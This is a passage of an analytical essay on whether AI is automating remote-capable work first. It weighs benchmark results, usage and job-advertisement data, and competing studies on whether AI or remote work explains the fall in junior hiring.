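
Ease of checking probably helps AI to automate work, but it isn't essential. Logos were among the first projects that agents completed, even though no test can prove that a logo is good. This may be because many different logos would satisfy the same client, while a floor plan has to match one particular building. Models had also become good at generating images by then.

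The gap also isn't obviously growing. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, while its score on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but there is no sign in these figures that AI is falling behind on work that only people can judge.

Part of the difficulty is that "open-ended" can mean two things. The result may be hard to check, or the instructions may leave the worker to decide what to do. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are often hard to check but come with a detailed brief. Planning research at Epoch is difficult in both ways, which may be why the same models still fall short there. Separating the two, and adding the cost of a mistake, gives a better account of these cases than location does:

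| Work | Can a person do it remotely? | Are the instructions clear? | Can someone check it quickly? | How costly is a mistake? | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive charts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually low | Often completes the work |
| 3D building models | Yes | Yes | Only with specialist software | Moderate | Had improved by July 2026, but often fell short |
| Planning research | Yes | Often not | No | Moderate | Produces drafts that a person has to correct |
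| Reading scans | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes not for months | High | Mostly assists radiologists |
| Taxi driving | No | Yes | Usually | High | Drives without a person in some cities |

Taxi driving shows that work can be automated even when mistakes can do serious harm. A passenger gives a destination, and Waymo can measure whether the car arrives, how often it brakes hard and how often it crashes. Waymo was also able to test its cars for years with a safety driver on board and open the service one city at a time. A hospital can introduce software gradually too, but it may have to wait much longer to find out whether the software was right.

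Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. The 240 freelance projects would allow a better test, because all are remote and human evaluators have already judged the results. Researchers could rate each project for how clear the brief is and how easily the agent can check its own work, then see which rating better predicts success.

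## Whether AI is used most in remote-capable work

Test results show which work an employer could hand to AI, but usage records and job advertisements give a better idea of what people use it for. These sources show people using AI mainly for computer work, most of which they could do from home. However, AI use is very uneven within remote-capable work, and it is hard to tell whether working remotely has itself increased AI use.

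### The tasks people bring to Claude

Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude use by the 2023 labels of Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks that a language model alone could speed up accounted for 68% of use, and tasks with no exposure accounted for 3%. By GPT-4's labels, the first group makes up only about 15% of the tasks listed in O*NET, and the second makes up more than 40%. Nearly all physical work is labeled "no exposure", so this is good evidence that people use Claude mainly for desk work.

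Anthropic's usage data is weaker evidence about which workers use Claude most, because it matches conversations to tasks rather than to the user's job. When a roofer asks Claude to write a quote for a customer, the conversation may count towards a clerical or sales occupation, making it look as if roofers don't use AI. Microsoft's Copilot measure could have the opposite error, because it is based on broad work activities and may count AI use by people at computers towards an on-site occupation.

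Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. iAfrica reported that in Anthropic's sample of a million consumer conversations and a million requests from business software, all from November 2025, ten tasks made up nearly a quarter of the consumer use and almost a third of the business use. Much of this was writing and modifying code. According to The Decoder, programmers and customer service workers rank highest on observed exposure, the measure Anthropic builds from such records. Both groups can often work from home, but so can many people whose work hardly appears in the records.

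### Remote-capable jobs with little sign of AI

Job advertisements provide a separate check, because some employers ask for AI skills or describe AI tools as part of the job. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) ranked US occupations by how many of their advertisements offered remote work, and separately by how many mentioned generative AI, in the year to September 2024. Only five of the top twenty occupations for remote work were also in the top twenty for AI, and two of the five were kinds of software developer.

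| Occupation | Advertisements offering remote work | Advertisements mentioning generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | 43% | Under 0.8% |
| Insurance underwriters | 31% | Under 0.8% |
| Technical writers | 30% | 6.1% |
| Mental health counsellors | 29% | Under 0.8% |
| Writers and authors | 23% | 5.8% |
| Software developers | 21% | 1.7% |
| Computer programmers | 21% or less | 8.5% |

Actuaries, who had the highest share of job advertisements offering remote work, were not on the AI list, and programmers topped the AI list but were not on the remote list. Ranking occupations by remote work would have identified technical writers but placed them below underwriters.

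Schubert also reports that AI adoption is higher in the remote jobs within an occupation. This is true of technical writers, for whom 16% of remote job advertisements mentioned generative AI. For interpreters and translators, 20% of remote advertisements mentioned it, compared with 3% of all advertisements, though some of those employers may have wanted people to train or check AI systems. But remote advertisements for software developers and marketing managers mentioned AI slightly less often than other advertisements for the same occupations.

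Job advertisements can miss a lot of AI use, particularly when AI replaces people. Customer service representatives are not in Schubert's top twenty for AI, although they rank near the top in Anthropic's records. If AI answers most of a company's calls, the company has little reason to mention AI when hiring people to answer the rest, and it won't advertise the jobs that AI has replaced. The advertisements also date from before AI agents could do much office work, so actuaries may well use AI more now.

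### Assistance and automation

A job can involve heavy AI use and still need a person. After accounting for how often Claude succeeded at each task, Anthropic found it proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Yet Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimated that an agent could do only 6% of the work of database designers and administrators completely. Both findings can be right, because Claude might write a working database query while a person still decides what the database should contain and who may change it.

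Observed exposure can't show whether AI takes over tasks more often in remote-capable jobs generally. It combines assistance and automation in one score, and coding probably accounts for much of the automation that Anthropic records. The measure counts all requests from business software as automation, and those requests are even more concentrated in a few tasks than consumer conversations are.

### Did going remote lead firms to adopt AI?

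Schubert mainly asked whether working remotely makes a firm more likely to adopt generative AI later. The study measures remote work as the share of a firm's full-time job advertisements that offered fully remote or hybrid work from January 2021 to September 2022. The period ends there because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Adoption is the share of advertisements that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024. Across 87,032 firms, an average of 6% of advertisements offered remote work and 0.09% mentioned generative AI.

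A simple comparison could mislead, because managers who like new technology might embrace both. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had gone remote for another reason, namely competition for staff. If other local employers can let people work from home, a firm may have to offer the same, provided that its own jobs allow it. Schubert scored advertisements from 2019 with Dingel and Neiman's telework measure and calculated:

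pressure to go remote = average teleworkability in the cities where the firm hires × teleworkability of the firm's own jobs

Suppose an insurer's jobs score 0.8 and a restaurant chain's score 0.2. In a city that averages 0.4, the insurer's pressure is 0.32 and the restaurant chain's is 0.08. If the city average is 0.6 instead, the figures are 0.48 and 0.12, so the insurer's pressure rises four times as much as the restaurant chain's. Schubert controlled separately for the city average and the firm's own score, which leaves only the extra pressure on firms whose jobs can be done remotely. Other controls included industry, AI exposure and how often the firm had asked for skills such as machine learning in 2019.

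Schubert also compared occupations within the same firm, which removes any general enthusiasm for technology that its managers might have. The table shows how much the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI rises, in percentage points, when the remote share is 10 points higher:

| Comparison | Simple association | Estimate based on local competition |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 0.035 | 0.4 |
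| Between occupations in the same firm | 0.005 | 0.7 |

An increase of 0.4 points is more than four times the average share of 0.09%. Schubert got a similar estimate, 0.46 points, when using long local commutes as the source of pressure instead, and the effect remained after leaving out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle. Without technology companies, the estimate between firms fell by about half. Schubert found no sign that the firms under more pressure had already been moving towards AI skills, remote work or more highly educated staff between 2017 and 2019.

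These checks make it less likely that technology-minded firms explain the whole result, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The estimate between firms is about 12 times the simple association, and the one within firms is more than 100 times as large. Schubert's explanation is that firms that chose remote work freely were less inclined to adopt AI. That is possible, but a small flaw in the method could also change the estimates a lot. For example, an insurer in a city full of offices might learn about AI from its neighbours in a way that a restaurant chain wouldn't, even if nobody worked from home.

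The estimate within firms has also changed a lot. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2025) put it at 2.2 points, using a different method to predict which occupations would go remote.

### Two reasons remote work might encourage AI

Schubert proposes that firms can reuse what they built for remote work, such as data systems and technical teams, when they adopt AI. A firm may also turn to AI because remote work has gone badly. In Schubert's model, remote work makes AI more attractive if:

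C + gρD > gr

C is what the firm saves on installing AI because it already has some of the systems, and g is the amount of work AI can take over. ρ is the coordination lost when people work apart, D is how much the work depends on good decisions, and r is the productivity gained by working from home. If people get much more done at home, the firm loses that gain when it automates their work. If working apart makes their decisions worse, the firm loses less by replacing them.

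To test this, Schubert looked at firms that require staff to come to the office, taking the requirement as a sign that remote work had disappointed them. Among these firms, a 10-point higher remote share raised AI mentions by about 1 point, compared with 0.4 points at other firms. The result fits the theory, but Schubert could identify office requirements only at companies in Compustat, a database of mostly listed companies, and treated all other firms as having no such requirement. The comparison is therefore partly between large listed companies and everyone else.

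### Remote hiring after ChatGPT

If firms use AI to replace remote workers, their remote hiring should fall. In the 2025 version, Schubert compared the tenth of firms whose jobs were most exposed to AI with a weighted mix of less exposed firms whose remote hiring had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Fully remote jobs had made up 18.2% of the exposed firms' advertisements. After ChatGPT came out, that share fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 19%. The exposed firms also advertised fewer jobs overall, so they didn't simply move remote jobs into the office.

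Schubert grouped the firms by their exposure to AI, not by how much they had adopted remote work, so the finding doesn't show that firms that went remote early were more likely to cut remote jobs later. UCLA Anderson Review, however, described the finding as a cutback by companies that had invested heavily in remote work.

The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall. The gap opened in the last quarter of 2022, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November, two-thirds of the way through that quarter. Few firms could have reorganised their hiring around it in a month. Technology companies were making large layoffs at about the same time, which Schubert acknowledges may have affected remote hiring. Schubert left this estimate out of the August 2026 version, so it is a weak basis for claiming that AI has begun to replace remote workers.

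### Telework and automation software in Japan

Baldwin and Okubo (2023), in *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?*, asked a similar question about Japan. They first charted 38 groups of US occupations by Dingel and Neiman's telework scores and Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation scores. About 12 million workers, or 10% of those classified, were in groups that scored above average on both, such as general clerks and finance professionals.

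The chart showed no clear correlation between the two scores, whereas Lambert and Schindler found a correlation of 0.77 with a newer AI index. Frey and Osborne had considered robots as well as software, so many manual jobs scored high for automation. Baldwin and Okubo say another 21 million workers have jobs that are easy to do remotely and hard to automate. That group includes cooks, cleaners and construction workers, so they almost certainly meant jobs that are hard to do remotely and easy to automate.

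The Japanese evidence comes from seven surveys of about 10,000 workers each, from March 2020 to June 2022. The share who teleworked rose from 6% to 25% early in the pandemic, then settled at around 17%. Respondents also reported which of 16 kinds of software they used at work. Baldwin and Okubo reasoned that the pandemic had pushed firms into telework but not into automation. If telework and automation were substitutes, automation software should have spread less where telework software spread more.

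Researchers found that the use of software that takes over tasks, such as programs that copy a clerk's clicks and keystrokes, grew most in the occupations where the use of telework software, such as Zoom and Slack, also grew most. The use of software for managing staff and accounts did not follow this pattern, and may have grown slightly less in those occupations.

In the September 2021 survey, the share of people in each occupation who expected to telework had a correlation of 0.86 with the share who expected AI or robots to assist or replace them. In some jobs that keep workers close to machinery, such as agricultural engineering, far fewer people expected to be replaced than assisted. This fits Gallacher's suggestion that AI is more likely to help on-site workers than to replace them, but these are only workers' expectations from before ChatGPT.

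Baldwin and Okubo call their evidence preliminary, mainly because they had no figures for how many workers software had replaced. The survey also covered only people who still had jobs. If automation had removed half the clerks in an office and the rest worked from home with more software, their answers would make telework and automation look like complements. The first survey didn't ask about automation software, so there is no measure of it from before the pandemic.

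### Complements or substitutes?

Economists usually call two things substitutes if people buy more of one when the other becomes more expensive. Baldwin and Okubo had no price data, so they checked whether firms adopted both together. That can give the wrong answer when something else raises demand for both. For example, wet weather increases sales of both umbrellas and raincoats, although someone with a good raincoat may not need an umbrella. Similarly, the pandemic could have led firms to buy every kind of office software at once.

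AI's effect on remote-capable work also depends on the job. Baldwin and Okubo give the example of Otsego County, New York, which used an IBM chatbot to answer routine questions about Covid-19 while cutting staff by half. The chatbot did work that people could have done by phone from home. Automatic translation adds remote work when it lets a firm hire a remote worker who doesn't speak its language, though it may also take work from a translator.

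Remote work and AI can be complements in a firm's investment but substitutes in its hiring. The data systems a company built for its remote staff may make AI cheaper to install, and the AI may then do some of their work. Schubert's finding on adoption and the Japanese software figures are both about investment, so neither shows whether remote workers' jobs are safe or about to disappear.

### Three explanations for the overlap

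The simplest explanation is that the same tasks suit both remote work and AI. A technical writer can draft a manual from home because it consists of text, and a language model can help for the same reason. In Schubert's data, the simple association between remote work and AI almost disappears when the comparison is made within firms and accounts for each occupation's usual level of AI use. That suggests that most of the overlap comes from the kinds of jobs and firms involved. If so, a telework measure can still help predict where people will use AI, but bringing workers back to the office won't make their tasks harder for AI to do.

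Some firms may also be early adopters of new technologies and practices in general. Schubert found that firms that had hired more people with data and machine learning skills before the pandemic later offered more remote work, and were quicker to adopt generative AI when their jobs were exposed to it. An actuary's chance of working with AI may therefore depend partly on the employer, which a single score for all actuaries can't capture.

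The remaining possibility is that remote work itself makes AI easier to adopt, as the economist David Deming has also suggested. Managers of remote workers have to write down instructions they could otherwise give in person, and the accumulated messages and recorded meetings could give an AI system the context it needs. Schubert used a language model to classify companies' calls with investors and found some support for part of this idea. In 44% of the calls that described adopting generative AI, companies said their existing data infrastructure had helped. More than a quarter of the calls about investing in remote work also mentioned data infrastructure.

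But data infrastructure includes customer databases and sales figures, which a company might have had even if everyone had stayed in the office. A better test would compare remote and in-office teams that do the same work at the same firm, and check whether the remote teams' written records make AI more useful to them. If they do, the advantage should last after a team returns to the office, because the firm would still have the records.

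## Junior hiring: telling the effects of AI and remote work apart

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

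Many of the occupations exposed to AI also went remote during the pandemic, and remote work could discourage employers from hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to automation. If so, a telework measure might predict which jobs have become harder for young people to get without showing which jobs AI is taking over.

### The payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford co-authors used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into fifths using the 2023 exposure index by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group therefore fell by about 19% relative to the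 less exposed group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so there was no sign of widespread job losses in the records. The rate at which young workers left fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs, so employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Changes in base pay differed little by exposure.

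The best sign that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of which tasks people hand over to Claude (automated use) and which they do with its help (assisted use). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated use. The difference shrank steadily with age, and assisted use had no clear relationship with young people's employment. Remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But occupations with more automated use may differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all of these results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

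The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Government payroll records support the direction of the result. In a Census Bureau working paper cited by Meng and Chen (2026) in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, L. C. Tucker found a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

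### Hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler, who found the 0.77 correlation between remote work and AI exposure, argue that studies like this one may attribute to AI an effect of remote work. They assembled two datasets covering the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. One contains 243 million new hires, which Revelio Labs compiled from online résumés, mostly on LinkedIn, and the other contains 407 million job advertisements.

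They calculated the junior share of hires, meaning the share of new hires who entered at the bottom two of the seven seniority levels that Revelio assigns from job title and work history. They also calculated the share of advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience. The junior share of hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

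They then tested whether the fall was steeper in occupations with more AI exposure or more remote work, using the same AI index and job-advertisement measure as in their ranking. To show the scale, they compared occupations two standard deviations apart. For remote work, that is roughly the gap between construction carpenters, who are about one standard deviation below the average, and financial analysts, who are about one above.

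When Lambert and Schindler tested AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring equally well. Scoring two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted that an occupation's junior share of hires would fall by about 5 percentage points more by 2025, and that its share of advertisements open to people with little experience would fall by about 3 points more. For remote work, this means that about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

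With both measures in the same regression, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of a two-standard-deviation gap in each measure. The figures are averages for 2023 to 2025, so they are smaller than the effects for 2025 alone.

| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, allowing for AI | AI alone | AI, allowing for remote work |
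|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −3.4 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm and occupation | −3.8 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| Advertisements asking for little experience, by state and occupation | −2.1 | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Advertisements asking for little experience, by firm and occupation | −2.2 | −2.3 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

The hiring data are consistent with a larger AI effect than these averages suggest. Given the standard error in the first row, the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.6, so it could still be most of the original 2.7 points. The advertisements are stronger evidence against an AI effect, because the plausible range in the last row excludes a fall of more than about 0.4 points.

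These estimates also can't show how much of the national decline remote work caused, because they compare occupations with one another. If the junior share fell by 8 to 11 points overall, and by 5 points more for financial analysts than for carpenters, it presumably fell substantially for carpenters too. Remote work and chatbots are both unlikely to explain the decline among carpenters. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Lambert and Schindler describe remote work as a predictor of the "relative decline" in early-career hiring, where their May abstract said "decline".

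### How one cause can look like two

The separate estimates could be similar even if only one of the two causes was real. When researchers leave out a cause that is correlated with the one they are studying, some of its effect shows up in their estimate. With both measures on the same scale:

apparent AI effect = true AI effect + correlation × true remote-work effect

Suppose AI had no effect on the junior share and remote work lowered it by 5 points. With a correlation of 0.77:

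apparent AI effect = 0 + 0.77 × (−5) = −3.85

A researcher who looked only at AI would conclude that it had lowered the junior share by almost 4 points. The ordinary correlation of about 0.71 suits this calculation better than the rank correlation, and gives 3.6 points. It also nearly reproduces Lambert and Schindler's table. For hires by firm and occupation, it gives −0.9 + 0.71 × (−3.1) = −3.1, compared with their separate estimate for AI of −3.2.

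Conversely, if AI had caused the whole 5-point fall and remote work had no effect, remote work would still have appeared to lower the junior share by almost 4 points in a study that left out AI. The correlation shows that a study of either cause alone could be badly wrong, but it doesn't show which one caused the fall.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, researchers need occupations that rank high on one measure and lower on the other. There are a fair number of these, because about half of the variation in AI exposure is unrelated to remote work. David Deming explains in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring fell more in jobs that rank relatively high on remote work, such as law, than in jobs that rank relatively high on AI exposure, such as reception work.

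The result depends somewhat on how remote work is measured. Lambert and Schindler tried six combinations of measures on each of their four outcomes, and remote work had the larger effect in 22 of the 24 cases. Both exceptions used firm-level hiring data and measured remote work with Dingel and Neiman's telework classification instead of job advertisements. With that classification and Felten's AI measure, the AI effect was −1.57 points per standard deviation and the telework effect was −0.89. With the 2023 AI index, the two effects were almost equal.

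One possible reason is that the telework classification is cruder, so it removes less of the remote-work effect from the AI estimate. Another is that remote work may change junior hiring because team members work apart, in which case the remote work employers actually offered should predict hiring better than whether a job could be done from home. Actual offshoring also predicted workers' losses better than offshorability did.

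In one of many other checks, Lambert and Schindler left out each broad occupational group in turn. The remote-work effect remained each time, so computing jobs don't explain it. In the UK, however, the hiring data by occupation showed significant effects of both remote work and AI.

### Firms that offered remote work

Occupation scores can't show whether a particular firm went remote, so Lambert and Schindler also checked whether each firm had advertised any remote or hybrid jobs within each broad occupation in 2021 or 2022. They compared firms that had with firms that hadn't but whose jobs were similarly suited to remote work and similarly exposed to AI.

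By 2023 to 2025, the junior share of hires had fallen about 1.2 percentage points more at the firms that had offered remote work than at other firms. The share of job ads open to people with little experience had also fallen about 1 point more at the remote-work firms, though part of that difference may reflect a trend that began before the pandemic.

This is better evidence about remote work than the occupation scores, because it compares firms with similar jobs that made different choices about remote work. But those choices may also have affected AI adoption. Schubert found that firms that went remote were later quicker to adopt generative AI, so some of the 1.2 points could come from AI. Lambert and Schindler couldn't test this because they had no broad enough measure of firms' AI adoption.

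### Supervision and learning

Remote work could reduce junior hiring even if juniors' tasks stayed exactly the same. Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that a junior employee is partly an investment. Juniors take up some of their seniors' time, and the firm puts up with this because they will eventually become seniors themselves. In their model, the value of a junior to the firm is:

V(junior) = [s + λ × V(senior)] ÷ (r + λ + δ)

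Here s is what the junior adds each year after subtracting pay and the cost of supervision. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. The firm hires more of whichever group is worth more to it. If the two are equally expensive to recruit:

junior share of hires = V(junior) ÷ [V(junior) + V(senior)]

Suppose a senior worker is worth $100,000 to the firm and a junior worker adds $5,000 a year. Each year a quarter of juniors become seniors and a fifth leave, and the interest rate is 5%. A junior is then worth ($5,000 + 0.25 × $100,000) ÷ (0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05), or $60,000, and 37.5% of hires are junior.

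Now suppose the team goes remote. Supervision takes up another $3,000 of senior time a year, and only a fifth of juniors become seniors each year because they learn more slowly. The junior's value falls to $22,000 ÷ 0.45, or about $49,000. With the senior's value unchanged, the junior share of hires falls to about 33%, even though software has taken over none of the work.

Lambert and Schindler found another sign of this mechanism. If remote work makes juniors less valuable relative to seniors, the gap between their starting pay should widen more in occupations with more remote work. It did, but it did not widen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI.

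The most direct evidence comes from a Fortune 500 company. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed article written with Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, Emanuel (2026) reports that employees there received more feedback and mentoring when they sat next to their colleagues. Feedback fell sharply even over short distances, and younger workers lost the most.

The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them, but it still preferred experienced people for teams spread across different places. This comparison helps separate the effect of remote work from that of a general downturn or a new AI tool, which would probably have affected both kinds of team. The evidence on feedback comes from software engineers at one company, though, and a bank or law firm may train beginners quite differently.

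### Young graduates' unemployment and pay

Emanuel and her co-authors also estimated how much remote work has contributed to unemployment among young American graduates. The unemployment rate for graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. The rate for older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%.

The rise came from jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In jobs that are harder to do remotely, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to that of older graduates in 2020 but soon returned to normal. Because so many young graduates work in jobs that can be done remotely, the three economists calculated that remote work could explain 64% of the increase. They report that the differences between younger and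 older workers persisted when they held AI exposure constant.

An increase of 0.6 points is small, and 64% of it is about 0.4 points, or roughly four in every thousand young graduates in the labour force. The economists describe the calculation as "back-of-the-envelope". The share attributed to remote work could include the effects of anything else that hurt young people in remote-capable jobs after 2019, such as a slump in technology hiring. The calculation is therefore better evidence that unemployment rose among young people in these jobs than that remote work caused the rise.

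*Same Occupations, Different Clocks* (2026), a working paper by Temple University economist Joshua Mask, separates the effects of AI and remote work by their timing. Remote work took off in 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, so an effect that appeared in between can't have come from chatbots. According to Temple University, Mask used data from the government's monthly household survey from 2012 to mid-2026. New workers in remote-capable occupations earned about 1.8% less per hour and 2% less per year than those in other occupations. Mask found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

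Lower pay does not necessarily leave these workers worse off. On a $50,000 salary, 2% is $1,000, and Mask points out that working from home might save about that much in commuting costs. Pay might also be lower because students learned less during the pandemic, or because higher interest rates hurt the companies that hire for these jobs. Mask can't tell from the study whether remote work alone is responsible.

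The lack of an AI effect on pay is also consistent with the payroll evidence, where the gap appeared in hiring but not in base pay.

### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Other evidence comes from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than people in jobs such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, whereas one would expect it to have kept rising if AI were the cause.

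Interest rates fit the timing better, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Once Frank and colleagues allowed for higher rates affecting exposed occupations more, they found no significant additional effect in the period after ChatGPT. The Stanford team, by contrast, found that controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap they had found almost unchanged. They acknowledge, however, that their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects industries that produce goods and may not capture the effect on office work.

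Insurance claims are a poor guide to junior hiring because people looking for their first job often can't file them. Frank and colleagues so also examined the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million graduates. Those who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to start in an AI-exposed job, and the difference again appeared before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of what language models can do found their first jobs faster, which suggests AI had not made those skills worthless.

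Lambert and Schindler's hiring data show a similar pattern. In Forked Lightning, Deming notes from their chart that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Generative AI can't have caused that drop, which is roughly half of the eventual fall, but it could have caused some of the rest.

Young workers in these jobs also lost ground in downturns before generative AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's AI exposure scores to industries in earlier periods and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. In the recent period, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to the older group and to other industries. The relative decline was about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession.

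So a relative decline in employment among young people in exposed jobs does not by itself show that AI is the cause. In the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment appears to have held steady or risen slightly. Either AI or remote work could explain why only the young were affected.

### The Stanford team's reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding measures of remote work to their own analysis, including the one Lambert and Schindler used. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers firms that ADP had tracked since 2018.

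| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 |
| Remote work offered in advertisements | −15 |
| Dingel and Neiman's telework classification | −17 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| Remote work in advertisements, degrees and interest rates together | −8 |

Remote work accounts for at most about 3 of the gap's 18 points, whereas it accounted for most of the AI effect in Lambert and Schindler's data. Education accounts for much more of the gap. With all three controls, the gap falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

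Whether to control for education depends on why young graduates struggled. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, exposed jobs lose young workers partly because they need a degree, and controlling for education hides some of AI's effect. If graduates struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the control is right and the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. The Stanford team treats the two estimates as a range.

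They also found the gap among occupations that Dingel and Neiman class as impossible to do from home, and took this as a sign that remote work and outsourcing can't fully explain it. This test is weaker than it looks because the highly exposed occupations in this group include bookkeeping clerks, whose work Blinder rated highly offshorable. If Dingel and Neiman misclassified these clerks, part of the gap could still come from remote work or offshoring.

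Their other main argument is that the gap kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, after remote work had levelled off. This counts against a temporary cause. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its 2018–19 level relative to other jobs, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

A widening gap in junior employment is less persuasive evidence against a lasting change such as remote work than against a temporary one, because a single cut in hiring takes years to show up fully in employment. Suppose people start these jobs at 22 and leave the age group at 26, and employers cut hiring by a fifth at the start of 2023 and keep it there. Employment in the age group would be 5% lower after one year, 10% lower after two, and 17.5% lower by mid-2026, although employers had made only one cut. In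 practice, people start and leave these jobs at every age, so the adjustment would usually be faster, but the gap can still widen long after its cause has stopped growing.

The timing within firms fits AI somewhat better. Meng and Chen report that the Stanford team, in a February 2026 note, controlled for firm-wide changes and found that the decline became statistically detectable only in 2024. But the team has since found that these estimates are sensitive to how it processes the data.

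### Different outcomes, different periods

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Outcome | Who it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of people employed | Ages 22–25 at US firms | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires and advertisements | New hires in four countries | 2017–19 compared with 2023–25 |
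| Emanuel | Unemployment rate | US graduates under 29 | 2017–19 compared with 2022–24 |
| Mask | Pay, hours and employment | New US workers | 2012 to mid-2026 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims | US workers of all ages | 2015 to October 2025 |

The junior share of hiring can fall even when firms hire as many juniors as before. If a firm hires 60 juniors and 40 seniors one year, then 60 juniors and 50 seniors the next, its junior share drops from 60% to about 55%. In Lambert and Schindler's data, hiring at the two lowest levels fell by between 12% and 29%, depending on the level and the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%. Remote work could plausibly contribute to both changes, since a firm that hires remotely can choose from experienced people all over the country.

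Lambert and Schindler also define "junior" very broadly. In 2019 about two-thirds of new hires in the US counted as junior, and many of them must have been well over 25. If AI mainly affects people just out of university, this measure would dilute the effect.

The studies also use different starting dates. The Stanford gap begins in November 2022, after firms had gone remote, so it leaves out any earlier change in hiring. Lambert and Schindler start from 2017–19 and include it. Remote work may therefore explain more of the fall since 2019, and AI more of the fall since 2022.

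These differences don't settle the whole dispute. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they controlled for remote work. Their result may differ from Lambert and Schindler's because they had to define juniors by age instead of seniority, but the payroll firms may also differ from the employers on LinkedIn.

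The case for remote work as a cause of the decline in junior hiring is stronger for the years before 2023, because several studies found that the decline began before most employers had access to generative AI. Researchers have also observed, inside a company, a mechanism by which remote work could have this effect. AI has a better case for the period since 2024, when the youngest workers fell furthest behind in occupations where people delegate tasks to it. Most of these studies cover little of that period. Only the Stanford data and Mask's reach 2026, and AI agents capable of much office work were still new in 2025.

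### Remote work first, then AI

Deming doubts that it makes sense to choose between the two explanations. In Forked Lightning, he argues that remote work and AI weakened different parts of the entry-level office job, one after the other.

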